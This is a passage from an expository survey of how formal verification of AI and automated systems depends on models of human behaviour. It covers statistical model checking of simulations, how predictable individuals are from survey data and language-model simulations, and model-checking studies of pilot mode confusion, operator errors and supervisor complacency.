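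Epidemic models have the same problem. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) found several sets of assumptions that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. Models with similar results for the first wave could therefore forecast different second waves, because the size of the second wave depends on how many people are immune.

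One response is to use fewer rules. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with one that has extra transmission parameters. Plausible changes to those parameters changed the results more than switching to the simple model did, so, according to the paper, the complicated model has little advantage for setting policy. But a model without schools can't show the effect of closing them unless someone works out that effect separately.

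Another response is to find better evidence for the rules. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues, 2021) reviews how laboratory experiments have improved them. The Austrian model is also less exposed to the Lucas critique than a fitted Phillips curve, because its agents keep updating their forecasts as the economy changes. But they update only their forecasts of output and inflation. A simulated household would spend the same share of a tax cut whether the government announced it as temporary or permanent, which is close to the mistake Lucas found in the tax-credit estimates.

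### What a verifier can prove about a simulation

For a very small model, a verifier can examine every possible state and calculate exactly how likely a bad outcome is. This quickly becomes impossible. Even if each of 100 depositors is only in or out of the bank, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. *Statistical model checking* instead runs the simulation many times at random and uses the results to bound the probability. If the runs are independent, the share that end badly is within ε of the simulation's true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, if the number of runs n satisfies

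n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 500 simulations, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 6 percentage points, however complicated the model is. The bank model produced a run on deposits in 130 of 500 simulations, so its true probability of a run is between about 20% and 32%. A margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 simulations. If the specification allows at most a 2% chance of failure, 149 simulations without a failure are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the model meets it. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million simulations without a failure.

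The result is a property of the simulation, within a stated error. More runs shrink the sampling error but can't correct a wrong rule. If the simulated probability of failure is 1% and the real one could differ by 5 points because the rules are wrong, the lowest upper bound that can be guaranteed is 6%, regardless of the number of runs. The code also has to implement the rules as intended, which software proofs could help verify. Even reproducing CovidSim's results was difficult. The outside researchers could match Report 9 exactly with the original code in one cloud environment, but not on a Linux machine.

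As with the AI lending system, a verifier can also require the specification to hold for a range of values. Report 9 has enough results for a rough example using the reproduction number. Suppose the specification is that patients never need more than about 5,000 intensive-care beds, Great Britain's emergency capacity. The policy keeps isolation and quarantine always in force, and switches on distancing and school closures at 300 weekly admissions. The peak is then 2,200 beds for a reproduction number of 2.0 and 4,700 for 2.6, and the policy meets the specification at all four values the report tested. With a threshold of 400 admissions, it fails at 2.6, where the peak is 5,600 beds.

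A full check would repeat each simulation many times and also vary the effect of distancing, because all these results assume that every household cuts its other contacts by 75%. The policy depends less on predicting people because the measures start whenever admissions reach the threshold, whatever the cause. But Ferguson and colleagues estimate that new measures take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, and an epidemic that doubles every five days grows about eighteenfold in three weeks. So the proof still needs limits on how much contact people have, both during those weeks and once the measures begin.

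## Predicting individuals: life outcomes and people simulated by language models

A simulated economy or epidemic can get the totals roughly right even if its agents don't resemble real individuals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But an AI system that gives medical advice or approves loans deals with one person at a time, and a proof that it won't harm someone may depend on predicting what that person will do. Sociologists have measured how well anyone can predict a person's life several years ahead. More recently, AI researchers have tried to predict single choices and survey answers.

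### The Fragile Families Challenge

A long-running American study, originally called Fragile Families, follows children born in large cities around 2000. Before releasing the data from age 15, its researchers held a prediction competition, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, from birth to age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. The 160 competing teams predicted these outcomes for families whose results they had not seen.

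The organizers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

so perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child. With 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

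Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries were only slightly better than a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly helped. For evictions, layoffs and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced these events.

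A model with a low R² can still give correct probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of families are evicted. A model that gives every family a 6% risk has an R² of zero but is perfectly calibrated. A verifier could use it to estimate how many of 10,000 families will be evicted, but not to show that a particular family's risk is below 1%.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to investigate the errors, including many whose children had much better or worse grades than the winning algorithm predicted. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they divide the expected squared error into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences in outcomes among people with identical data, and *learning error* comes from the difference between the algorithm's prediction and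 those people's average outcome. Suppose two children have identical records but grade averages of 2.0 and 3.0. The best single prediction is 2.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. An algorithm that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.3² = 0.09, for an expected squared error of 0.34.

The interviews revealed several causes of irreducible error. One boy, called Charles in the paper, attended an online school and had a predicted grade average of 3.15. In the term being predicted, he had moved his schoolwork to the basement, where he played video games, and his actual average was 1.75. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this. In other cases, the survey had missed something important, such as the neighbor and grandparents who helped a girl through a chaotic childhood. But Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

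Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Adding variables reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because there are more possible patterns to learn from the same number of families. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate how much each type of error contributes. They expect low predictability to be the norm for this kind of survey data, except when the prediction covers a very short time or an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts it well.

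A much larger test on the same families supports this. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, trying up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a single-variable regression. The most predictable outcomes included the parents' marriage, household income and the child's height. For height, a regression using only the child's sex and relative height at age 9 did as well as the best complex model.

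Cantrell and colleagues used only conventional machine learning, so their results don't show how well newer methods would do. Asking people better questions may improve predictions more than using better algorithms. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and colleagues in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government database did, mostly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

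### Centaur and the next choice in an experiment

Choices in psychology experiments should be easier to predict than life outcomes, because each choice comes moments after the last one. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and wrote out each session as text. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on this text to predict the choices, and named the resulting model Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table converts the paper's scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the choices people actually made. Tasks offer different numbers of options, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

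| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. This is impressive for a single model, but in sequential tasks Centaur sees the participant's real earlier choices before each prediction. Suppose someone chooses option A 52 times and then option B 48 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If the same model had to generate a whole session from its own earlier choices, starting with A, it would choose A every time.

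A verifier needs a model that can produce the whole session, because when an AI system acts on simulated people, each new situation depends on what they have already done, and there are no real choices to correct the model's errors. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself in three experiments. In one, the horizon task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

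*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from running Centaur by itself. People in the horizon task explore more when they have more turns left in which to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. In another task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but switched more realistically. The benchmark in that task was a simple learning model, not human data, so the result is weaker evidence about people. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a model designed for the test predicted human choices better.

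### Whether Centaur follows the instructions

A world model has to predict how people react when an AI system changes their situation, so it matters whether Centaur uses the description of the situation. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

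The false instruction is an ambiguous test because the record given to Centaur showed a participant who often pressed other keys, so ignoring the instruction was a sensible way to predict the next choice. The results still show that Centaur can score highly without the instructions, so a high score is poor evidence that it would respond correctly to new ones. Ding told Live Science that researchers may not notice that a model has learned shortcuts instead of the task if the training and test data contain the same shortcuts.

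Other critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Science* (2025) reports their complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman speed. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur describes behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for examining the training data more closely before interpreting such a model's performance.

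One reply is that a simulator doesn't need to explain anything. Namazova and colleagues, although critical of Centaur, accept this and cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold. Some evidence also suggests that Centaur's simulated choices are useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of decision-making from experiments on simulated participants. The paper reports, based on ten human experiments the agents had not used, that such theories can generalize to people.

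For a safety proof, the missing mechanism matters most when conditions change. The two macroeconomic models that agreed under a central bank's old rule gave different predictions under a new rule. Two models of a person could likewise agree on the training data but give different predictions once an AI system starts giving advice that nobody in that data received.

### Simulations of 1,052 real people

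Centaur's training data contain little about who the participants are. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers to a standard social survey with the person's own. The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the figure is not the share of answers that were right.

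A 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the unadjusted figures. The last column shows each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Answers correct | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
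| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the adjusted scale, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews and surveys still help a great deal. The simulation that combines them closes two-thirds of the gap between the score for the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

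The simulations did not help predict what people do with money. The participants also played five economic games for real stakes, choosing, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Compared with the participants, the simulated people made choices closer to those that maximize earnings. This is a more serious failure for a safety proof than a wrong survey answer, because the proof depends on what people do.

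The simulated people were also too similar to one another. The spread of their survey answers was 70% of the real spread when the model knew only demographics and 87% when it had interviews and surveys. Suppose a trait is normally distributed and only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 740, react dangerously to an AI system. In a simulation with the right average but 87% of the real spread, the figure would be about 1 in 3,500. With 70% of the spread, it would be about 1 in 110,000, and the system would appear to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 that it breaks.

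Park and colleagues found the opposite problem when they repeated five published experiments with simulated people. The simulated effects were in almost the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but the combined simulation exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five experiments. A developer who tested a safety warning on these simulated people might expect it to work much better than it would.

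Researchers have had mixed results in extending such simulations to new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a model called SOCRATES, which its developers trained on responses from experiments. In new studies, it matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than the model they started from. The paper's own simulation correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than the alternatives it was compared with. But on new questions, it matched the real distribution of answers less closely than two alternatives did. To match that distribution, 4.7% of its answers would have had to change, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% of theirs.

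### From a good average to a guarantee

As with recession forecasts, even a much better average score would not be a guarantee. Suppose people react dangerously to an AI system in one situation out of 1,000, and a model predicts every reaction correctly except the dangerous ones. The model is 99.9% accurate, but a verifier that relies on it will conclude that the system is perfectly safe.

To bound the probability of a rare failure directly, we can count trials with real people, much as statistical model checking counts simulated runs. If the true probability of failure is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, we need enough successful trials that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if p were 1 in 10,000:

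0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

This means about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

The trials must be independent. Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants each answered about 150 survey questions, but the resulting 158,000 or so answers are not independent trials, because one person's answers are related to each other. If 1,052 people each tested a system once and none came to harm, we could claim only that the probability of harm is below about 1 in 350.

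The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Centaur's training data include twice as many people as the calculation requires, but they were volunteers in psychology experiments, not patients deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. If users change their habits or the developers update the system, the old trials may no longer apply. Simulated patients can't replace real ones, just as more runs of an agent-based model can't correct a wrong rule in it.

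### Auditing a simulated person

An engineer can check the maximum hand speed assumed in a light curtain's design by measuring how fast people move their hands, and anyone can read the rule in the Austrian model that a household spends 94% of its income. Centaur's assumptions about people are spread over some 70 billion numbers, and nobody can identify which of them encode how a person reacts to bad news. Auditors can test its behavior on examples, but they would need tens of thousands of examples from the conditions of use to rule out rare errors.

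The audit may also become outdated, because, as Park and colleagues warn, the company behind a closed model can change its behavior from one version to the next. GPT-4o, an older model, distorted their results in different ways. They don't fully understand why the interviews improve accuracy. They estimate that the transcripts contain a direct answer to about one survey question in ten and give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

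Dalrymple and colleagues see a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in models of people, but Binz and colleagues give an example in which it nearly disappears. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model suggested a simple rule, in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The rule fit the data better than earlier theories but worse than Centaur.

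Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations produced a human-readable model that fit as well as Centaur. A verifier could then use this model without having to trust Centaur.

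Simulated people can similarly help find mistakes in a safety specification or a world model. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation, built for emergency planning, of about 13,000 people at a university graduation. Many attend with family or friends, and some have accessibility needs. Suppose a planner has proved that everyone can leave the stadium in ten minutes if they all walk to the nearest exit. If a simulated father walks the other way to find his daughter, the planner has a possible counterexample to the assumption about exits. The model can't be used to estimate how many fathers would do this, but the planner can check by asking some or watching a drill.

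The designer of a factory press could have used the same method to anticipate that workers might switch off the light curtain or reach in with a bare hand to clear a jam. The designer would then add each plausible behavior to the list that the proof must cover. Finding no new behaviors is weak evidence that the list is complete, especially because simulated people vary less than real ones and may not do the strangest things that real people do.

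## Pilots and automation: checking a system together with its operator

Listing everything people might do is easier when their work follows a procedure. Pilots, nurses and machine operators learn fixed sequences of steps, and their machines accept only a few kinds of input. Researchers can therefore put a machine and its operator into one formal model and check how they behave together. Some of the early work concerned autopilots, which had a record of surprising pilots.

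### A climb past 5,000 feet

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 flight simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells one incident from a report by Palmer. A crew had leveled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's *altitude capture*. While capture is armed, the aircraft climbs only to the altitude the pilot has entered.

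Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this mode disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. Earlier in the climb, that would only have changed how quickly the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. This time it took the autopilot out of the leveling-off mode, and with the capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the button that holds the current altitude. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet, where on a real flight it could have met other traffic.

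The capture had armed correctly and then disarmed. The only warning was that the letters ALT disappeared from one window of the display, and no one could notice that and stop turning a wheel in a tenth of a second.

This is an example of *mode confusion*, in which a machine is not in the mode its operator thinks it is in, so a familiar action has an unexpected result. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists design flaws that can cause it. A machine may change mode without a command, behave differently in one mode than in all the others, give too little sign of a mode change, or have a display that people misread.

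### Checking the autopilot against the pilot's beliefs

Rushby described both the autopilot and the pilot's idea of it as *state machines*, sets of states with rules for moving between them. He then used a *model checker*, a program that explores every state the model can reach. If some sequence of events breaks a requirement, the program prints that sequence.

Rushby's autopilot has two variables. One is its mode, which can be climbing at a set vertical speed, climbing at a set airspeed, leveling off, or holding altitude. The other is whether the capture is armed. The pilot has a single belief, which is whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In the pilot's mind, the capture button turns this on, and it stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot presses the button again. The requirement is that the belief is always correct. The model checker took 0.24 seconds to find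 a sequence that breaks it:

| Event | Mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Leveling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the incident by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft holds its new altitude. When Rushby made this change, the model checker found another surprise. Pressing the altitude-hold button during a climb now disarmed the capture, although the pilot still thought it was armed. Leveson and Palmer's own specification had the same problem, which they had not reported. After Rushby corrected it, the model checker found a third surprise, in which the pilot cancels the capture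 while the aircraft is leveling off, but the aircraft levels off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the capture button during that maneuver. The model checker explored all seven states of the final version and found no disagreement.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief can flip to the wrong value at any moment. He added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and assumed the pilot looks at it before every action. With the light, none of the pilot's actions had a surprising result.

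The model assumes very little about what pilots do, since they may press any button at any time. It does not represent altitude, so the model checker explores impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting close to it. These extra sequences can cause false alarms but can't make the checker miss a real surprise. The strong assumptions are about what pilots believe and, in the last version, whether they look at the light. Nobody can observe a pilot's beliefs directly, so Rushby chose plausible ones and suggests using training materials as a guide. He did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot. That matters less for finding errors in a design, which was his purpose, than it would for proving there are none.

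### Writing down the operator's task

Rushby's model represents the pilot's beliefs but not the pilot's tasks. An operator task model describes those tasks. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and colleagues developed one language for writing such models, the *Enhanced Operator Function Model* (EOFM). It represents a task as a tree, in which activities that serve a goal divide into smaller activities and finally into single actions such as pressing a key. An activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and being complete. The model also specifies how the parts of an activity fit together, for example whether the operator must do all of them in order or exactly one of them.

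A pain pump gives patients medication within limits that a nurse or technician programs. Bolton and Bass, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, note that a wrongly programmed pump could cause an overdose. In a simplified, invented version of the programming task, the nurse's first activity is to set the dose. This activity can start when the pump shows the dose screen. The nurse types a number, then presses enter, and repeats these steps while the displayed dose differs from the prescription. The activity is complete when the two match, and the nurse may then press start.

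A program translates the tree into a state machine in which each activity is ready, executing or done. The analyst combines this with models of the pump, its screen and buttons, the prescription and the surroundings. If the specification is that the pump never runs with the wrong dose, the proof is easy, because the modeled nurse never presses start until the numbers match.

### Generating mistakes

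A proof is more useful if it covers a nurse who makes mistakes. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu add mistakes to a task model automatically in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (2012). At each step, the operator can skip the correct action, repeat it, or do any other available action before, after or instead of it. With the invented pump, the nurse might forget to press enter, type a 5 twice and set a dose of 55, or press start while the screen still shows the last patient's dose.

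The model counts the operator's mistakes and allows no more once the count reaches a limit the analyst chose. Without a limit, the modeled nurse could do anything, and the task model would be pointless. The limit also keeps the calculation manageable. If a procedure has ten steps and each can go wrong in five ways, there are 50 ways to make a mistake at one step, 1,125 at two, and 15,000 at three. Swapping two steps counts as two mistakes, because the operator does one step too early and then skips it at the proper time. A proof that allows only one mistake therefore doesn't cover a swap.

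Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu tested the method on a model loosely based on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which need a current about 100 times as strong and a device called a spreader to weaken the beam. The specification is that the machine never fires at the X-ray power level without the spreader in place.

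If the operator makes no mistakes, the model meets the specification. With one mistake allowed, the model checker found a sequence of events that kills the patient. The operator wants the electron beam but presses X instead of E, sees the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back, presses E, confirms the data and fires. By then the spreader has moved away, but the power is still falling from the X-ray level. The operator's only mistake was the first keystroke.

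The repair made the machine wait until the power was at the right level before it could fire. The new design met the specification with up to four mistakes. But the number of states grew exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed, and one very small test model with eight mistakes exceeded the computer's 16 GB of memory.

*A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) presents a later method that generates mistakes by breaking the rules for when an activity may start, repeat or end. It also lets the operator misremember a value or enter a wrong one. In their tests, the number of states grew only linearly with the number of mistakes, up to 16. They applied the method to the radiation machine and to a pain pump, allowing at most one mistake in each.

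| Model | Mistakes allowed | Result | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation machine, 2012 method | 0 | Safe | 1,648 | 0.9 seconds |
| Same | 1 | Unsafe | – | 44 seconds |
| Same, repaired | 1 | Safe | 114,708 | 47 seconds |
| Repaired radiation machine, 2019 method | 1 | Safe | 685,632 | 2.7 seconds |
| Repaired pain pump, 2019 method | 1 | Safe | 1,198,592,964 | 2 hours 57 minutes |

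The two repairs differ in how much they depend on the operator. The radiation machine checks its own power level, while the pump requires the nurse to review the prescription before treatment starts. A tired nurse may well enter a wrong dose and then confirm it without reading it. The proof does not cover this case, because it allows for only one mistake and the nurse has made two.

### Comparison with real accidents

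Most of the evidence that these models match real operators comes from accidents they reproduce. Rushby's model checker found the incident from the NASA study, and the radiation model failed in much the same way as the Therac-25. Wang and Pinto describe a formal logic of belief that other researchers applied to the crash of Air France flight 447. That analysis reproduced the investigators' conclusion that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays. In each case, the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they built the model.

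Bolton, Molinaro and Houser also modeled Apache helicopter pilots who fly between targets, ask by radio for permission to fire, and must never fire on targets on their own side of a border. They ran 56 checks, most of which introduced mistakes at a single activity or action. The checks took 34 hours, and 39 of them found a way for the pilot to attack friendly forces. In one group of these, the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets permission to fire based on it, which matches real incidents. They count this match as evidence that the method is valid, but it is weak evidence, because a method that finds danger in most of its checks is likely to find the known danger too. They had no helicopter to test the other predictions on.

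Earlier results also show that a list of mistakes can be incomplete. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate mistakes by having the operator misapply the conditions in the task model, as when a nurse thinks an activity is complete and it isn't. According to the 2019 paper, methods based on such lapses could not find the failures that methods based on wrong actions found in the pump and the radiation machine, and vice versa. An analyst using only one kind of method could therefore have declared a machine safe despite a fatal flaw that the other kind would have found. The 2019 method finds both failures, but that doesn't show that it would find others.

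A stronger test would be to check a new machine before anyone uses it, publish the predicted failures, and compare them with the mistakes operators then make.

### Drone operators who get tired

In these models, every mistake is equally possible, however rare it is in practice. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses probabilities instead. In its example, a drone photographs points on a road network that also contains restricted zones, where flying is dangerous. The drone mostly flies itself, but the operator aims the camera, decides whether the drone must circle again for a better picture, and chooses the next road at certain checkpoints.

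In one version, the operator gets a good picture 90% of the time when the workload is low and 80% when it is high, and each workload is equally likely. After ten pictures the operator is tired, and both rates fall by 30%. The average number of attempts needed for a good picture then rises from about 1.2 to about 1.7. Combining this operator with a model of the drone gives about 60,000 states, but the software that Feng and colleagues used can handle about ten billion.

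The software calculates the best flight plan for a given operator and what that plan can guarantee. For a mission to three of the points, the shortest expected time is about 400 units, with an average of 0.75 visits to restricted zones, though some missions will have more. If the mission may take 1,040 units, the drone is guaranteed to avoid the zones on every mission in the model.

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and describe their numbers as fictional, though chosen to agree with general findings about fatigue and workload. The results depended most on which roads the operator tends to choose, and less on fatigue, so anyone using the method would first need good data on route choices.

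A second version of the model leaves these choices nondeterministic, because operators may need to redirect the drone for unforeseen reasons. Requiring a flight plan that works for every choice was too strict, since an operator could send the drone around in circles forever. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed that, with some probability, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. If that probability is one half, the drone chooses at every second checkpoint on average and can eventually finish. It is easier to measure how often operators delegate than how they choose between particular roads.

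Another approach is to correct the operator's commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes a simulated drone mission in which a model of the human operator's strategy violated the specification with probability 0.496. An algorithm then looks for a modified strategy that meets the specification. With one such algorithm, the probability of a choice differed from the human's by up to 0.418, so the drone would sometimes act quite differently from what the operator wanted. Operators who notice this may start to steer differently, and the strategy the proof relies on would no longer describe them.

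### Operators who leave the procedure

Operators are easier to model because training, checklists and supervision make their behavior regular, but most people who use AI systems have none of these. Even for pilots, Wang and Pinto consider it a challenge to extract an accurate mental model. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no standard task to deviate from, so an analyst has no task to put in the tree.

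Trained operators improvise too, and the 2012 method handles this badly. If the modeled operator reaches a situation where the procedure has no next step, the model checker abandons that sequence. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a real operator might try the task another way, start again or give up. So the proof leaves out the moments when people are most likely to invent a workaround, as the press operator did when he cleared a jam with his bare hand.

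An analyst can cover workarounds by assuming that the operator may use any control at any time. This is practical only when the machine can enforce the specification by itself. A pilot can always crash an aircraft, so any proof that it won't crash has to assume that the pilot more or less follows the procedure.

Rushby defends simple models by pointing out that testing has gaps too. Test pilots behave much more like real pilots than a state machine does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In hardware design, exploring a simplified model completely usually reveals more problems than exploring the real thing partially. He recommends using both simple models and testing. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a more detailed simulation to look for automation surprises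 early in design. Rushby's defense is a convincing argument for using model checkers to find flaws, because designers can examine each reported flaw and decide whether it is real. When the model checker finds nothing, they have no flaw to examine, and any conclusion that the system is safe depends entirely on the model's accuracy.

### Paying less attention to reliable machines

People who monitor a machine pay less attention when it rarely fails. Researchers call this *complacency*, and Wang and Pinto report that people miss a larger share of automation failures when the automation is more reliable. More than half of the leading airline captains in one survey thought complacency was the main cause of accidents. Some researchers object that the concept has more common-sense appeal than scientific basis, and it has no agreed definition. But attention does decline during long periods of watching.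 Feng and colleagues cite a study in which people's response rates to signals started to fall after as little as three minutes and leveled off at 70 to 80% of their initial value.

Suppose an automated system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its supervisor misses 5% of the errors (these numbers are invented). An error gets through once in 20,000 hours. The developers then make the system ten times as reliable. If the supervisor still missed 5%, an error would get through once in 200,000 hours. But if the supervisor relaxes and misses 30%, one gets through about once in 33,000 hours. The system is safer than before, but a proof that used the old miss rate would overstate the time between missed errors by a factor of six.

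The supervisor's miss rate depends on the system being supervised, so the Lucas critique applies to this pairing of one person and one machine. A cautious verifier could assume that the supervisor misses every error. The new system would then have a guarantee of one error in 10,000 hours. This guarantee wouldn't depend on anyone's attention, but it would understate the system's real safety because the supervisor stops most errors in practice.

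To credit the supervisor with catching some failures, the model has to describe how the supervisor's attention changes. Feng and colleagues model fatigue by counting the operator's tasks and lowering accuracy after a certain number. A model could similarly count the hours since the last failure and raise the miss rate as that number grows. Wang and Pinto describe a theory in which complacency develops through experience with the automation, but they find that few formal models of operators handle probabilities.

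Measuring the miss rate is also difficult, because a reliable system makes few real errors. Developers could insert harmless false errors and count how many the supervisor catches. This would keep supervisors more alert, so the measured rate would apply only while the tests continue. Supervisors might also learn to recognize the false errors.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent that asks a person to approve its actions creates the same two problems. Mode confusion can arise in the permission system. Suppose a user lets an agent delete files without asking and thinks this permission ends with the current task, but the software keeps it until the user closes the program. During the next task, the agent may delete files that the user expected to be asked about. A model checker could find this sequence as easily as Rushby's found the missed altitude, because permissions have few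 states.

Software updates can confuse people who understood the old version. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against the behavior of another, such as the A340, to see where pilots who switch need extra training. Developers could do the same with the permission rules of successive versions of an agent.

The agent is harder to model than an autopilot with four modes, and the approval step depends on the user's attention. In a task model, the user reads the proposed action, compares it with the request, and approves or rejects it. Skipping the reading is a single omission, but the user may do it repeatedly in a session, and it becomes more tempting each time the agent turns out to be right. A limit of one or two mistakes would therefore be hard to defend.

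How much the user's behavior matters depends on the specification. A developer can examine the permission system and prove that the agent never deletes a file without approval, however careless the user is. To prove that the agent rarely deletes a file the user wanted to keep, the developer also needs to know how often users approve requests without reading them.

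## Self-driving cars: proofs from worst-case limits on other drivers

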